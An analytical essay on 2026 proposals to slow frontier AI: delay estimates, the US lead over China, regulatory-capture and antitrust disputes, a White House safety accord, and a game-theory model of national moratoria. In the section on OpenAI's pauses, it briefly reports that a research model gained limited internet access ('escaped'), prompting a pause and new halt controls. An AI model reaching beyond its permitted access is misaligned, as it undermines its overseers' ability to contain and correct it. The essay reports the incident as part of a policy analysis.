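*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. A model from the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works, predicts that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. A 14-day wait, applied to every model while AI was improving rapidly, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation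 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slows progress.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. A critic who wants AI companies to stop development won't be satisfied with the 60 to 90 days either.

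### How much of the lead can a country spend?

Amodei's plan required America to keep its lead over China, and Anthropic had argued in May 2026 that the country's main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage". The size of the lead therefore limits how long American companies can wait.

Chinese developers have typically matched American models after about seven months. If the waiting period delayed the United States by three and a half to five months and China did not slow down at all, the delay would use up 50 to 70 per cent of that lead. A four-month lead might disappear. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay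 ahead.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip bills that he supports for this purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

China might also slow down without an agreement. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) points out that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and learn much from the answers of American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, but if China slowed down for even half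 as long as the United States, the United States would lose much less by slowing down.

Making a slowdown conditional on China staying behind could make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials have little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep them behind, particularly if it comes with chip restrictions. An exaggerated report of China's progress could also end the slowdown.

### "Regulatory capture"

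David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had been making similar criticisms since September. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

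Sacks is right that a company can slow down whenever it likes, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But Amodei wants a law because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said fears about AI were "becoming a panic". If the danger is small, companies don't all need to slow down, so the dispute over a law depends partly on the dispute over risk.

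The suspicion that self-interest motivates proposals to slow down has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An equal delay for everyone keeps the leader in front, and audit costs weigh most on small companies. Karpf still wants regulation, but he doesn't want an AI company's chief executive to design it.

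Some details of the plan count against the charge. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would restrain whichever company had just made the biggest advance. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they obeyed a federal law. In 2025, OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws, which would have helped them more directly. These details do not prove that Amodei's motives are pure, but Congress could judge the rule without knowing his motives by asking which companies it would slow down and who would choose the evaluators.

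*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Any bill would go to a new Congress in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses.

### When agreeing to wait might be illegal

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that stop competing can charge more for worse products. A pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement, even if the companies made it for safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

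On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

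The plaintiffs will need to show more than similar opinions, because several executives can say publicly that a slowdown would be wise without having agreed to anything. But even a weak case can discourage useful conversations. A company's lawyers may tell its safety staff not to discuss schedules with a rival, although the rival's schedule is what the company most needs to know before it can safely wait.

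Critics of an antitrust waiver fear that companies would use it to protect their profits. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Patriot Post, objects to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust specialists who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

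Antitrust guidance could, for example, permit companies to share safety test results but not to agree on launch dates. That would help with research but would not reduce the pressure to launch first. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### Six companies and one set of deadlines

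President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI of every kind. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

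The White House later added dates. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Reuters gave January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

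Common deadlines apply the equal-delay idea on a small scale. If all six companies hire an auditor in the same month, none falls behind by doing so. But an audit slows a company down only if the auditor can make it wait, and a company that signed voluntarily can stop complying if a rival gets ahead. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Auditors who already work inside the companies would make a binding rule easier to enforce.

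### What it cost to stop alone

OpenAI paused some of its work more than once in 2026 without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

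The August and September pauses total about 25 days. That is long enough for an American rival to launch first, but only about an eighth of a seven-month lead over China. The August pause also affected only part of OpenAI's training.

OpenAI's later results show no obvious damage from the pauses. In November its GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, behind the 79 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to figures Mowshowitz reported that month. OpenAI was still among the leaders, though it might have been further ahead without the pauses.

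Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period and the later training date. Other news may have moved the price, or investors may have concluded that the delay was too short to matter, which would be consistent with Lifland's estimate of two or three days.

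Leading companies therefore seem able to pause briefly without falling behind, at least when the reason is easy to explain. OpenAI stopped for 11 days because a model had escaped. Managers may find it much harder to justify a pause of the same length to review whether a product might harm teenagers, because they can't point to a similar failure.

### When two countries would choose to pause

A government can make its own companies wait, but not those of another country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when self-interest alone would lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

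Each country chooses once, either to race or to pause. If a country that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI. A country that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk, but it can still win. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It wins safely | 1 |
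| Its rival wins safely | 1 − *W* |
| The winner loses control | −*C* |

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *C* is the cost of losing control, which both countries suffer whoever caused it. If both make the same choice, the country ahead wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one country races, its odds of winning are e^(0.15/σ) times as high. Write *p* for a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, so *p* is *P* for the leader and 1 − *P* for its rival. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause too when

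*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − *p*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *p*) − 1,

which is a higher threshold. For two equally matched countries, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
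| 1 | 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

Race framing could affect both inputs. People who believe that "whoever wins AI wins" are setting *W* at 1, which roughly doubles the cost at which a joint pause becomes possible (first and last rows). People who feel certain that superintelligence is within reach are assuming a low σ, which also favours racing.

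A large lead changes the result. If *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and one country leads by 0.3, the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both pause, and it does best to pause whatever its rival does. But the country behind can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing alone, and it will do so unless *C* is at least 3.93. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It exposes a tension in Amodei's plan, because a bigger American lead makes it easier for the United States to pause but reduces what China gains by pausing too.

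### Verification and perceived risk

In the middle range of the table, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the first row, if *C* is 3, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. That threshold rises to 79 per cent if *C* is 2 and falls to 20 per cent if *C* is 5. Inspections of data centres could provide that confidence, but Roussel and colleagues mention verification only in a footnote, as a practical obstacle. Their model also lets each country choose only once. In reality, a country that quickly caught its rival cheating could start racing again, which would make pausing less risky.

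The assumption that pausing removes all danger also helps the case for a moratorium. If a country that paused still had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the lowest cost at which two equal countries could both pause would rise from 1.59 to about 2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes open letters, American polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. None of this shows how officials would weigh losing control against losing to a rival, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Biden has since left office, and Trump has dismissed such warnings.

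More recent evidence is mixed. The July letter and the executives' statements suggest that people who build AI have become more worried. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for tighter control. This suggests official concern in Beijing, but a government afraid for its own power might respond with censorship and keep racing.

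### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House in late September, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI by November. In a November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American model escaped and attacked computers in China, for example, a quick call might stop Chinese officials from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

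A hotline could build some of the confidence that a pause would need, because each accident report would show that a government was willing to admit a problem to its rival. But a hotline does not limit training or require tests, and an accident report cannot reveal whether a secret project exists. A joint slowdown would need checks that did not rely on either government's word, and Trump was still refusing to slow down.

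### Competing on safety

Some people keep the language of competition but want rivals to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A careful company is supposed to attract people its rivals want to hire, which pushes the rivals to be more careful too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

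AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so recruits who favor careful companies can change those companies' incentives. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the claim, but other companies did publish safety policies after Anthropic published its own. However, recruits can only reward what they can see, and they can read a published policy more easily than they can find out whether a team cut its tests from four weeks to one.

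Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and safety. He considers even the safest current practice far from adequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

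Calling safety a race doesn't make it profitable unless someone pays for it. In the earlier example, a six-week review cost a company $60 million in lost sales. If its reputation for care brought in $20 million worth of customers and recruits, it would still earn more by skipping the review. Suppose a government bought AI only from companies that had completed such a review, and the contract was worth another $50 million. The review would then bring in $70 million, so the company could afford it without any promise from its rivals.
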